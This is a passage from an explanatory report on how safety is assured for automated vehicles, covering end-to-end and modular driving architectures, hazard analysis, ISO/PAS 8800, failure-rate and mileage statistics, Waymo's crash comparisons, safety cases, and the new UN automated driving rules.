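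|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo Driver | Level 4 robotaxis in service | Three large parts, trained end to end | An onboard layer checks every trajectory |
| NVIDIA DRIVE AV | Level 2 driver assistance for a Mercedes-Benz car; robotaxis announced | An end-to-end model | A second, classical stack, and a layer that chooses between the stacks' trajectories |
| Wayve AI Driver | Supervised rides in London | One network from sensors to motion | A "safety expert sub-system" appears in the company's diagram |

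Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the first of these designs. A "sensor fusion encoder" combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. Alongside it, a vision-language model, which processes images and text, interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is burning ahead, this model can prompt the car to turn around even if the lane is physically clear. A "world decoder" uses both outputs to predict other road users' behaviour and generate the car's trajectory.

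The model's parts exchange "embeddings", lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training. The model also produces explicit objects, attributes and road features, which Waymo uses for checking. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) also lists both objects and embeddings among the signals. Because its large models don't fit on the car's computer, Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them. Tests of a large model are therefore only indirect evidence about the model that drives.

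According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the validation layer checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop". Waymo also calls the layer AI-based, so it is less conventional than "hard backstop" suggests. In the 2025 description, the world decoder produces signals for trajectory validation. If the layer relies on those signals, it can share errors with the model it checks. The robotaxis that drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026 presumably had this layer, and it didn't keep them out.

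The chipmaker NVIDIA runs its end-to-end model alongside a "classical safety stack", which the company's product page describes as safety-certified perception and planning. The model and the safety stack each generate trajectories, and an arbitration layer evaluates them and selects one in real time, according to *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート AI技術の開発から社会実装 サプライチェーンの変化まで* (2026), Nikkei Business' sponsored report on a September conference in Japan.

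This design gives analysts a conventional set of layers in one half of the system, but it adds an arbitration layer that chooses between the two halves. Suppose a traffic light is green and a police officer is signalling the car to stop. The end-to-end model might plan to stop while the classical stack plans to drive on. If neither trajectory leads to a collision, a collision check can't decide between them. Analysts therefore have to treat the arbitration layer as a controller and ask when each of its choices is unsafe. This question may soon affect many cars. *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the ride-hailing company Bolt has chosen NVIDIA's software for at least 25,000 robotaxis in Europe, starting with data collection in Madrid in 2027.

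Wayve and Tesla describe simpler structures. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, agreed with an interviewer's summary of the system as sensor inputs, motion output and a "gigantic neural net in the middle". A licensed driver oversees Wayve's London rides, according to *Wayve and Uber launch autonomous rides in London* (Leggett, 2026). Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, contrasts his company's network with systems that separate perception, planning and control. He said at a conference that Tesla once used a modular approach because it was "so much easier to debug", but that the company found human values hard to write as code.

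According to Understanding AI, the differences are probably smaller than the companies suggest, and Wayve and Tesla may play down the modular parts of their systems because investors like the idea of a single network. An analyst should therefore ask for the actual interfaces rather than rely on a company's diagram.

### What the analyst loses

In Continental's design, an engineer can check the recorded object list, find that a pedestrian is missing and trace the fault to sensing. A monolithic model does not have to produce an object list. Without one, the car can still drive as if the road were empty, but the failure mode "data fusion drops the car ahead" no longer corresponds to an error in any message.

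A modular model keeps the interface but may have no specification for it. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. Understanding AI infers that Waymo's model describes each object with a learned list of numbers, which for a pedestrian might include the position of the head, arms and legs. This list could preserve useful clues, such as a turned head, that a hand-written format would leave out. But a reviewer can't check each number against a requirement, because nobody has specified what it should represent.

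A monolithic model also has no separate modules for engineers to test. They can test a separate stop-sign detector by counting the signs it misses. With a monolithic model, the nearest equivalent is to check whether the car stops, but the car could pass that test without the model detecting the sign. It may stop because the car ahead did, or because the model has learned that junctions of a certain shape usually have stop signs.

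Training the parts together can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the perception part reports every distance 2 metres too short, and the planning part has learned to add 2 metres. The car stops 1.5 metres behind a queue, as intended, so training on the final output corrects neither part. If engineers then fix the perception error without retraining the planner, the planner still adds 2 metres and aims for a point half a metre beyond the back of the last car. Braking at 2 m/s², the vehicle hits the last car at about 5 km/h.

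The same crash can happen without a repair if the perception error occurs only in daylight. At night perception is accurate, but the planner still adds its 2 metres and the car hits the queue. Testing the perception module alone would reveal a fault only in daylight, when the car drives safely. Engineers therefore need to test the parts together after every change and in each kind of condition.

### UniSTPA, from data to deployment

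An analyst using STPA as Continental did would draw an end-to-end model as one controller and examine the commands it gives on the road. Kou and colleagues extend the method by drawing a control structure inside the model and by starting the analysis before the model exists, when developers decide what it should learn from.

They analyze a Level 3 highway function called Navigate on Autopilot, in a car with cameras, lidar and other sensors. They list four losses (injury, damage to the car, traffic violations or disruption, and loss of users' trust) and six hazards, such as failing to keep a safe distance. They divide the system's life into five stages and look for unsafe control actions in each. The examples below paraphrase theirs.

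| Stage | What happens | Example of an unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Developers choose the roads, traffic and conditions to cover | They leave out the strong light contrasts at tunnel entrances and exits |
| Data preparation | Software combines sensor, map and motion data | The map marks temporary speed limits at roadworks incompletely |
| Closed-loop training | The model drives in a simulated world that responds to its actions | Training puts efficient cruising ahead of safe merging at ramps |
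| Verification | An evaluator scores trajectories and a validator rejects unsafe ones | The evaluator scores emergency manoeuvres too highly |
| Deployment | The model drives the car | The car carries out an emergency avoidance command too late |

In the training stage, the control structure divides the model into three modules: perception, navigation, and prediction and planning. Arrows show the commands and feedback between modules and between stages. The diagram also includes developers and drivers, so a developer's decision about data counts as a control action that can be missing, wrong or late.

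One possible failure in data preparation is that the system does not resolve conflicting sensor data at high speed. The analysis identifies three possible causes. The software may always prefer one sensor when the sensors disagree, the sensors may be badly calibrated, or the processing may not adapt to the conditions. The resulting requirements include continuously assessing each sensor's reliability and calibrating the sensors automatically.

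For an action in training, the inaccurate prediction of other drivers' lane changes, it links four causes to four requirements:

| Possible cause | Requirement, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| The training data contain too few complex lane changes | Add such scenes to the dataset |
| The model is too simple to use the early signs of a lane change | Give it a mechanism that follows movement over time |
| Delays between modules make predictions outdated | Share information between modules faster |
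| The training objective gives too little weight to predicting lane changes | Redesign the objective |

Kou and colleagues also design three monitors to run while the car drives, one each for the car's own motion, the quality of perception and the plausibility of the trajectory. A decision module then chooses among four responses: asking the driver to take over, reducing performance, "functional escalation" or deactivating the system. Developers also receive the monitors' findings and can, for example, add test scenarios after a trajectory problem or change the training after a perception problem.

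The method works best when the controller is a person. A reviewer can search a dataset for tunnel entrances before any car drives, without needing to understand the network. Such a search is especially useful at Level 5, where the data must cover every condition in which people drive.

Other entries are less useful. "Insufficient detection of small obstacles" is a result of training rather than a control action that someone could give differently. None of the published requirements contains a number, so an engineer couldn't show that a team had failed to "optimize the network architecture". Kou and colleagues say that most of their unsafe control actions would go undetected in an STPA of the operating system alone. This is almost true by definition, since 11 of their 14 examples come from the stages before deployment. An analyst using conventional STPA could still find many of them as causes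 by asking why the model gave an unsafe command and tracing it back to the training data.

The paper concludes that its case study confirms that the method is effective, but reports no trained model, no test of the monitors and no comparison with a second team using ordinary STPA. The responses would also have to change at Level 5. The car can't hand control to a driver, and deactivating the system is safe only if a separate fallback can drive the car to a stop.

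### Does naming the parts open the black box?

Kou and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their model of the internal modules effectively "decomposes" the AI black box. A box labelled "prediction" shows what the designers want that part to do. After joint training, the planner may use other information that reaches it through the same connection, or the perception part may do some of the prediction. The method also covers only modular models, which already have interfaces to draw, whereas anyone diagramming a monolithic model would have to invent them.

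A monitor for the car's motion can work with any design, and a trajectory monitor can work with any planner that produces a path, as most do. The perception monitor helps only if the planner uses the output that the monitor checks. In a model that passes both objects and embeddings to the planner, the object list could contain a pedestrian while the planner relies on embeddings that don't represent her properly. The monitor would approve the list, but the car could still hit her.

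Engineers can test for this by changing the internal data. In a simulation where the car brakes for a pedestrian, they could delete the pedestrian from the object list and rerun the planner. If the car still brakes, the planner is getting the information from somewhere else, and a monitor on the list is checking the wrong signal. If the car drives on, the list influences the plan in that scene. They would need to repeat the test for many kinds of objects and conditions, because the planner may rely on the list in daylight and on other signals at night.

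Claims of interpretability need the same kind of evidence. Waabi, which develops driverless trucks, calls its end-to-end trained system "fully interpretable". NVIDIA's latest driving model can generate explanations of its decisions in words, according to Nikkei Business. But an explanation is another output of the model and may not give the actual cause of the decision. If the explanation is that the vehicle is slowing for a cyclist, engineers should rerun the scene without the cyclist and check whether the vehicle still slows.

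### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, its specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, in December 2024. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems and extends ISO 21448 for their functional insufficiencies. Hazard analysis is outside its scope, so developers use those two standards to identify the vehicle's hazards and set its safety requirements.

In the document's introduction, ISO acknowledges that uses of AI vary too much, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements that would fit every case. ISO therefore focuses on how developers should build an assurance argument, which is a structured case, backed by evidence, that a project's AI is safe enough. The document deals mainly with machine learning, but ISO says it doesn't detail specific methods such as deep neural networks.

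Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, lists the requirements for each phase of development. Among other things, developers must:

- allocate safety requirements to the AI components and justify the choice of technology;
- look for gaps in the datasets that could lead to unsafe behaviour, and trace dataset requirements to safety requirements;
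- test the components that can be tested alone, and then the integrated system;
- analyse the safety of the AI system's outputs and, "where reasonably practicable", of its internal elements;
- report known weaknesses to the engineers responsible for the surrounding system.

Hawkins, of the University of York, applies these to a camera-based detector of road signs. The detector must detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and stay within a limit on false detections. Hawkins converts these three safety requirements into one score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. The score combines missed signs, false signs and errors of position, so a good result on one can hide a poor result on another. Hawkins says developers must justify the threshold by showing that a detector that reaches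 it also meets all three requirements.

The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of conditions. The detector must reach its score across four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, three of ambient light, three of obstruction and three of damage to the sign, which gives 1,728 combinations. The dataset in the example has about 52,000 images of 43 sign classes, an average of 0.7 images for each class in each combination, before developers set aside a fifth of the images for testing. Some combinations can't occur, and the developers add synthetic images, but the recorded data are thin even for this single function. A Level 5 vehicle also has to recognise the signs used anywhere in the region of the world it is designed for.

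A monolithic model fits this framework less easily, because it has no separate sign detector to test. The wording seems to allow the developer to argue that the whole network is one component and that analysing its internal elements isn't reasonably practicable. One annex to ISO/PAS 8800 covers identifying software units in systems based on neural networks, and another contains an STPA example, but both are informative and so impose no requirements. A developer who made this argument would need stronger evidence from other sources, such as tests of the complete car and an independent checker.

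Some networks offer a compromise. According to Understanding AI, Waymo's research model EMMA outputs detected objects and road features as well as trajectories, all from camera data. Engineers can score its object list much as they would a detector's, but they still have to show that the trajectory depends on the list's contents.

### Requirements for layers, or only for behaviour?

Supporters of layered requirements argue that any driver, human or artificial, has to detect a pedestrian before responding to her. Dolgov told Understanding AI that a monolithic design is easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. Waymo's engineers know what each module should do, so they can test the modules independently. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, says that pure end-to-end systems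 did not meet the company's safety standard. The article also notes that the standards Waymo recommends would favour its head start over rivals.

The opposing view is that requirements should apply only to the vehicle's behavior, because that is what injures people. The interaction failures in this field show that a company can meet every target for its modules and still build a dangerous car. Fixed interfaces may also discard useful information, as the filter in Apollo did when it removed valid predictions. Wayve's engineers say pre-programmed safety logic becomes "brittle" in situations its designers didn't foresee, as Shirouzu reported for Reuters in July 2026.

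Kendall comes close to this view. He told Sequoia Capital that it is naive to expect one line of code to explain an outcome in a complex intelligent machine, and that hybrids of rules and learning often combine the worst of both. He wants a "behavioral safety case", but he also says the architecture must be functionally safe, so he doesn't reject every requirement on the system's internal design. Wayve also has a commercial interest, since it sells the same model to many carmakers. One of them, Nissan, is still assessing it. Nissan's technology chief told Shirouzu that the system was the "most advanced" but that it was difficult to see how it makes decisions.

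Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Shirouzu that end-to-end models should be faster to develop but that he would not call either technology safer. The evidence from these companies is mostly descriptions of their own designs, which supports his caution.

Supporters of behavioural requirements are right that a standard shouldn't force every developer to build a separate perception module. It doesn't follow that engineers should test only complete trips. Licensing authorities judge people by how they drive, but they commonly check their eyesight as well. Engineers can similarly test each function from outside the car, by making the other two easy:

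| Function | Keep easy | Vary | Likely reason for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | One pedestrian crossing an empty street, on dry tarmac | Darkness, fog, clothing, partial cover | The car did not register her in time |
| Planning | Clear daylight, everything in view, good grip | Right of way, gaps in traffic, a school bus's signals | The car chose the wrong manoeuvre |
| Acting | A clearly visible obstacle and an obvious need to stop | Load, tyre wear, a weakened brake | The car did not carry out the stop as planned |

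A developer can run these tests on a monolithic model, a modular one or a conventional system, so a regulator could apply the same requirements to all three. The results reveal less about why a car failed than a recorded object list does. A car that fails to stop for a pedestrian in the dark may not have detected her, or it may have copied human drivers in its training data who seldom stopped at night. The developer needs better sensing in the first case and better driving examples in the second, but can tell the two apart only with evidence from inside the network.

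## Can showing that each layer is safe show that the vehicle is safe?

Engineers can show that a vehicle is safe by showing that each layer is safe, but only if they also check that the layers fit together and show that the requirements cover every situation the vehicle will meet. Covering every situation is especially hard at Level 5.

### From vehicle behaviour to parts

The argument has four steps:

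1. Engineers decide how the whole vehicle must behave.
2. They turn this into requirements and allocate them to the layers.
3. They verify that each layer meets its requirements.
4. They conclude that the vehicle behaves as it must.

The conclusion follows only if meeting all the requirements in step 2 is enough to produce the behaviour in step 1. Testing the layers in step 3 cannot show this.

In *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles*, Bagschik, Nolte and colleagues work through the first two steps for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph (40 km/h). A van parked just before the crossing hides two pedestrians, and another car is coming the other way. One hazard is that the car approaches too fast, so the safety goal is to approach at an "adequate" speed.

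The Braunschweig researchers deliberately don't assign a number to that word. The right speed depends on how far the sensors can detect objects, how hard the car can brake and what the van may be hiding, so the car has to calculate it while driving. The researchers then draw a "skill graph", in which each arrow means "requires". Approaching the crossing requires controlling speed, which requires decelerating, which requires the brake system. The skills and components in the table come from the graph, but the requirements are invented.

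| Skill | Layer | Illustrative requirement | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceive movable objects | Sensing | Add a pedestrian to the environment model within 0.3 seconds of the first clear view | Camera, lidar |
| Select target object | Planning | Send a braking trajectory within another 0.1 seconds | Planning software |
| Decelerate | Motion control and actuation | Reach 7 m/s² within another 0.1 seconds | Brake system |

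If the van hides pedestrians until the car is 12 metres away, a car that meets these requirements can stop in time from at most about 36 km/h. Planning therefore needs a further requirement to slow the car below that speed before it reaches the van. If a wet road limits braking to 5 m/s², the maximum speed drops to about 31 km/h. If sensing takes 0.5 seconds instead of 0.3, the maximum on a dry road is about 32 km/h. A requirement on one layer is therefore adequate only for certain levels of performance in the others.

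Bagschik and colleagues describe safety as an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to the whole system rather than its parts. They found an example in their hazard analysis of the unmanned roadworks vehicle from the aFAS project. Even when nothing failed, the road workers' responsibilities were unclear, and someone could have activated unmanned driving where it was forbidden. Reliable hardware and well-written software would not have removed that hazard, so the team changed the definition of the system. The skill graph helps engineers trace a requirement down to a component, but the researchers left for future work the task of testing that traceability through to validation.

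### What the sum of the failure rates leaves out

Suppose engineers show that each of the three layers fails dangerously no more than once in ten million hours. The rate at which any of them fails is then at most the sum:

1 × 10⁻⁷ + 1 × 10⁻⁷ + 1 × 10⁻⁷ = 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

For comparison, NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) puts the US death rate for 2025 at 1.10 per 100 million miles. At an average of 30 mph, that is 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. If every dangerous failure killed one person, a vehicle at the calculated limit would be about as deadly as today's traffic.

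The sum covers only failures of a layer to meet its own requirements. A fuller version has two more terms:

vehicle rate ≤ sensing + planning + acting + interactions + unspecified situations

If interactions cause one dangerous event per million hours, the total rises to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, even without the last term. This is about four times the US death rate. Making every layer ten times more reliable would reduce the total only to 1.03 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

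The sum of the layers' failure rates is still a valid upper limit when layers fail together, provided that each layer's rate includes failures from shared causes. But engineers can seldom test a layer for tens of millions of hours, so they often calculate its rate from the failure rates of its redundant channels. Suppose a layer has two channels, each of which fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and 2 per cent of those failures come from a shared cause. That cause alone makes the layer fail at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, twice the claimed limit.

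### What each layer must assume about the others

To address interactions, engineers can write a contract for each layer. The contract lists what the layer guarantees and what it assumes about everything else. For the pedestrian crossing, part of the contracts might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Layer | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The car turns no faster than it did in the sensor tests | Reports visible pedestrians within 0.3 seconds and marks hidden ground as unknown |
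| Planning | Ground marked as free is free, and the braking limit is up to date | Sends trajectories that allow the car to stop if someone steps out of unknown ground |
| Motion control and actuation | Each trajectory is recent and within the limits of grip | Follows the trajectory to within 30 centimetres and reports any loss of braking |

The engineers then look for a guarantee, or a fact about the road, that supports each assumption. Actuation reports any loss of braking, which supports planning's assumption about the braking limit. But no layer guarantees a limit on how fast the car turns, so sensing's assumption about turning is unsupported. The engineers must either add that limit to planning or test the sensors in sharper turns. The table also gives no deadline for actuation to report a loss of braking, so the planner could use an old limit until the report arrives.

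These contracts are circular because sensing depends on how the car moves, the car's movement depends on planning, and planning depends on sensing. The reasoning is still valid if each guarantee depends only on what the other layers did a moment earlier, and if every guarantee holds at the start. Safety at each moment then implies safety at the next, as in the proof of the RSS following distance. TuSimple's truck in Tucson would have failed the starting condition, because its control unit had not initialised.

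In October 2026, the UK presented initial considerations to UN experts on approving an automated driving system separately from the vehicle, as authorities already do with tyres and lights. According to the summary by GlobalAutoRegs, this could avoid repeated assessments for different vehicle types, but authorities would find it hard to split the requirements, companies might withhold information, and legal responsibility could be unclear. The UK suggests shared requirements for safety management, and validation in vehicles. Validation in vehicles is essential because any guarantee that the driving system can stop depends on the vehicle's brakes, weight and sensor positions.

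### Why the list of situations has no end

Contracts cannot reveal a situation that nobody considered. At Level 4, the design domain limits the number of such situations. A developer whose cars serve one city can survey every pedestrian crossing there and record where parked vans might hide people. If the planner assumes the route has no level crossings, the developer can check a map and keep the car off roads that have them.

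A Level 5 developer cannot support an assumption by excluding the places where it is false. Nor can anyone list every situation in the Level 5 domain, because the domain depends on what a competent human driver could manage. Roads, vehicles and local customs also keep changing, so even a complete survey may be out of date a year later.

Engineers can estimate the chance that the next unusual event will be of a type they have not yet recorded. A statistical method by I. J. Good and Alan Turing divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of events recorded. If a fleet has recorded 100,000 unusual events, and 200 types have occurred only once, that chance is about 200 in 100,000, or 0.2 per cent.

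This estimate assumes that future driving resembles past driving. Records from Phoenix, for example, give no estimate for a Norwegian mountain road in January. The method therefore suits a Level 4 service that stays in one area much better than a Level 5 vehicle entering a new one. The estimate also depends on how finely analysts divide events into types, and on whether the car records events it did not recognise as unusual.

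### How many miles would be enough?

Road driving exposes the complete vehicle to interactions and to situations missing from the specification. Its main limitation is that the worst outcomes are rare.

If fatal crashes happen at a constant rate λ per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−λn). Setting this to 5 per cent gives λ = ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. After n miles without a fatal crash, developers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 3/n. To show that it is no higher than the US rate for 2025, they need 3 / (1.10 × 10⁻⁸), or about 273 million, miles without a fatal crash. For the first-quarter 2026 rate of 0.99 per 100 million miles, they need about 303 million. Showing that the vehicle is at least twice as safe takes twice as many miles.

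Any fatal crash raises the requirement:

| Fatal crashes | Miles needed for the 95 per cent limit to equal 1.10 per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 273 million |
| 1 | 431 million |
| 2 | 572 million |
| 3 | 705 million |

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the number in the first row, but that row does not apply because Waymo vehicles have been involved in fatal crashes. Reyes Law's *Has Waymo Caused a Fatal Crash*, a law firm's count, lists three up to August 2026 and says the records do not establish that a Waymo caused a death. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that one was in Dallas, which Waymo's mileage total does not include. If the other two crashes fall within the total, the 95 per cent limit is about 2.3 per 100 million miles, roughly twice the US death rate.

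The limit is high because two events are too few for a precise estimate, so it doesn't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. The two rates also measure different things, since a collision between two cars that kills one person is one death but involves two vehicles. The national rate includes rural roads and old cars, while Waymo mostly drives in cities. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

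### What the crash comparisons show

Less severe crashes are more common, so they provide stronger evidence. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets in the same areas and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
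| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The first row represents about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the benchmark rate. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction is probably at least 85 per cent.

These are Waymo's figures about its own cars, but the company publishes the data, and the crash reports come from a mandatory federal scheme. *Rise of the machines* (Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), used the narrative reports of driverless crashes to identify those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. It then compared these with police-reported crashes involving human drivers. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile, according to Safe Home Alabama (2026). The filtering was necessary because people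 leave about half of all crashes unreported, while companies until 2025 had to report even a scraped undercarriage (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*). The study still relied on Waymo for some of the mileage data.

The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo reports 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes. One likely reason is that a car has little control over the driver behind it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 of the more severe crashes and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

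Newer cars have fewer crashes than older ones, but an insurance study led by Swiss Re, which Waymo cites, suggests that this explains only a little of Waymo's advantage. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90 per cent fewer than human drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

Two limitations matter more for a safety argument. Waymo combines miles from many versions of its software, so a harmful update could affect the whole fleet before the average changed much. At an illustrative 5 million miles a week, a new version would need about a year to cover 273 million miles, and Waymo would probably replace it before then. The crash totals also omit dangerous behaviour that does not cause a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus.

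### From Level 4 miles to Level 5

The data show that a driverless vehicle can combine sensing, planning and acting well enough to injure far fewer people than human drivers do on the streets where Waymo operates. They provide almost no evidence about conditions the cars don't encounter. Waymo notes that its cities have no significant snowfall, so neither its data nor the human benchmark includes snowy roads. The company can also withdraw its cars from roads where they perform badly, as it did with freeways, and remote staff can help the cars in confusing situations.

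A poor record in a small share of difficult driving can cancel out a good record elsewhere. Suppose a vehicle has one-fifth of the human crash rate in the 90 per cent of driving that resembles a Level 4 service, and ten times the human rate in the remaining 10 per cent. Its overall rate is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.18 times the human rate. Even 270 million miles in the easier conditions would not reveal the high crash rate in the difficult ones.

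Failures at Level 4 are more informative about Level 5 than successes are. If a robotaxi misreads a row of cones in San Francisco, a Level 5 car with the same software will probably misread similar cones elsewhere. A robotaxi reading the cones correctly is little evidence that the Level 5 car would recognise a road closure marked with branches.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

No single kind of evidence is enough, so developers combine several in a safety case, which consists of claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. A safety case resembles the assurance argument in ISO/PAS 8800 but covers the whole vehicle. For the pedestrian crossing, the main claim might be that the car always approaches slowly enough to stop for someone it cannot yet detect. The table gives an invented set of supporting claims.

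| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Each layer meets its requirements | Detector tests, timing measurements, brake tests | A detection that takes longer than 0.3 seconds |
| The layers fit together | Review of the contracts, STPA, tests with delayed or missing messages | An assumption that no guarantee supports |
| The complete car behaves correctly | Simulation, track tests with a dummy, supervised driving | A car that passes the van too fast in rain |
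| It continues to do so in service | Records of speed and visible distance at every crossing | Cars that often pass too fast to stop, even if nobody steps out |

Engineers can measure the last row before anyone is injured. A fleet may pass thousands of parked vans a day, so they could detect a harmful update within hours. Such measures are called safety performance indicators. A European Commission presentation, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, reported tests of two of them on recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and the time to collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that, given one crash and one normal drive, the measure ranks the crash as more dangerous about 88 per cent of the time. Automated cars may crash in different ways from human drivers, so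 developers would have to test the indicators again on their own fleets.

Waymo describes a similar division of work, using its safety case to decide before deployment whether a release is safe enough, and later crash data to check whether that process works. This order is reasonable because crash data from a release arrive too late to justify deploying it. As a result, outsiders who see only the crash data cannot judge the decision to release.

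A well-organised safety case can still be wrong. If nobody has thought of a hidden cyclist on the pavement, the main claim may be false even though every row of the table has good evidence. Independent reviewers can help by looking for missing claims as well as weak evidence. When field monitoring contradicts a claim, the developer has to re-examine the argument as well as repair the software.

### What the standards and the UN rules require

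UL 4600 is a voluntary US standard, first published in 2020, for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It is built around the safety case, in which the developer must argue that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The developer must also address a long list of topics and known pitfalls, obtain an independent assessment and monitor safety performance indicators in service. The standard does not prescribe a particular design, set of road tests or number of miles. The listed items are prompts, so a Level 5 developer can use them to find forgotten topics but not to prove that every situation the vehicle could meet has been identified.

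ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating automated driving systems. It connects functional safety, SOTIF and cybersecurity across development. It concentrates on Levels 3 and 4, so a Level 5 developer can use its methods but would have to extend them to a vehicle without a limited design domain. As a technical specification, it has a lower status than a full ISO standard.

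The United Nations rules come in two forms. Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 treaty that provides for countries to recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a separate 1998 treaty, whose members include countries with other systems, such as the United States. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describe the main duties. Manufacturers must:

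- run a safety management system for the whole life of the driving system, and submit it to audits;
- show that their simulations, track tests and road tests are credible;
- present a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk;
- monitor vehicles in service and report critical and significant occurrences;
- equip vehicles to record safety-relevant data.

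The rules rely on these duties more than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to session reports published with the *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* from UNECE, the UN body that hosts the vehicle forum. This suits automated driving, since a manufacturer could tune a car to pass any fixed list of scenarios. It also demands a lot of the authority's reviewers, who must be able to find a gap in the argument. A UK paper from September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, found requirements in the rules with no matching assessment, and assessments with no matching requirement. Japan has proposed that the UN experts consider whether end-to-end models need specific requirements, because investigators may be unable to find the cause of a failure.

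Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to its treaty members on 30 July and gave them six months to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them object. UN News had expected the new rules to take effect about a month after the June vote. In the United States, NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on an update to its guidance. The updated guidance may include a chapter on safety cases, but it will be voluntary.

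Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN standard of performance is a "competent and careful human driver". This is stricter than Waymo's benchmark, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo has modelled an attentive, unimpaired driver for simulations, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. An 82 per cent reduction compared with the average driver is therefore strong evidence of a benefit, but does not by itself show that a car meets the UN standard.

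A proposed amendment to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers choose how to apply the comparison, provided they explain their method and account for national differences. A Level 5 manufacturer would have to do this for every kind of road and weather in which people drive. On an icy mountain pass, for example, a careful driver might continue slowly, fit snow chains or turn back, and the manufacturer would have to justify its choice of which one the car should match.
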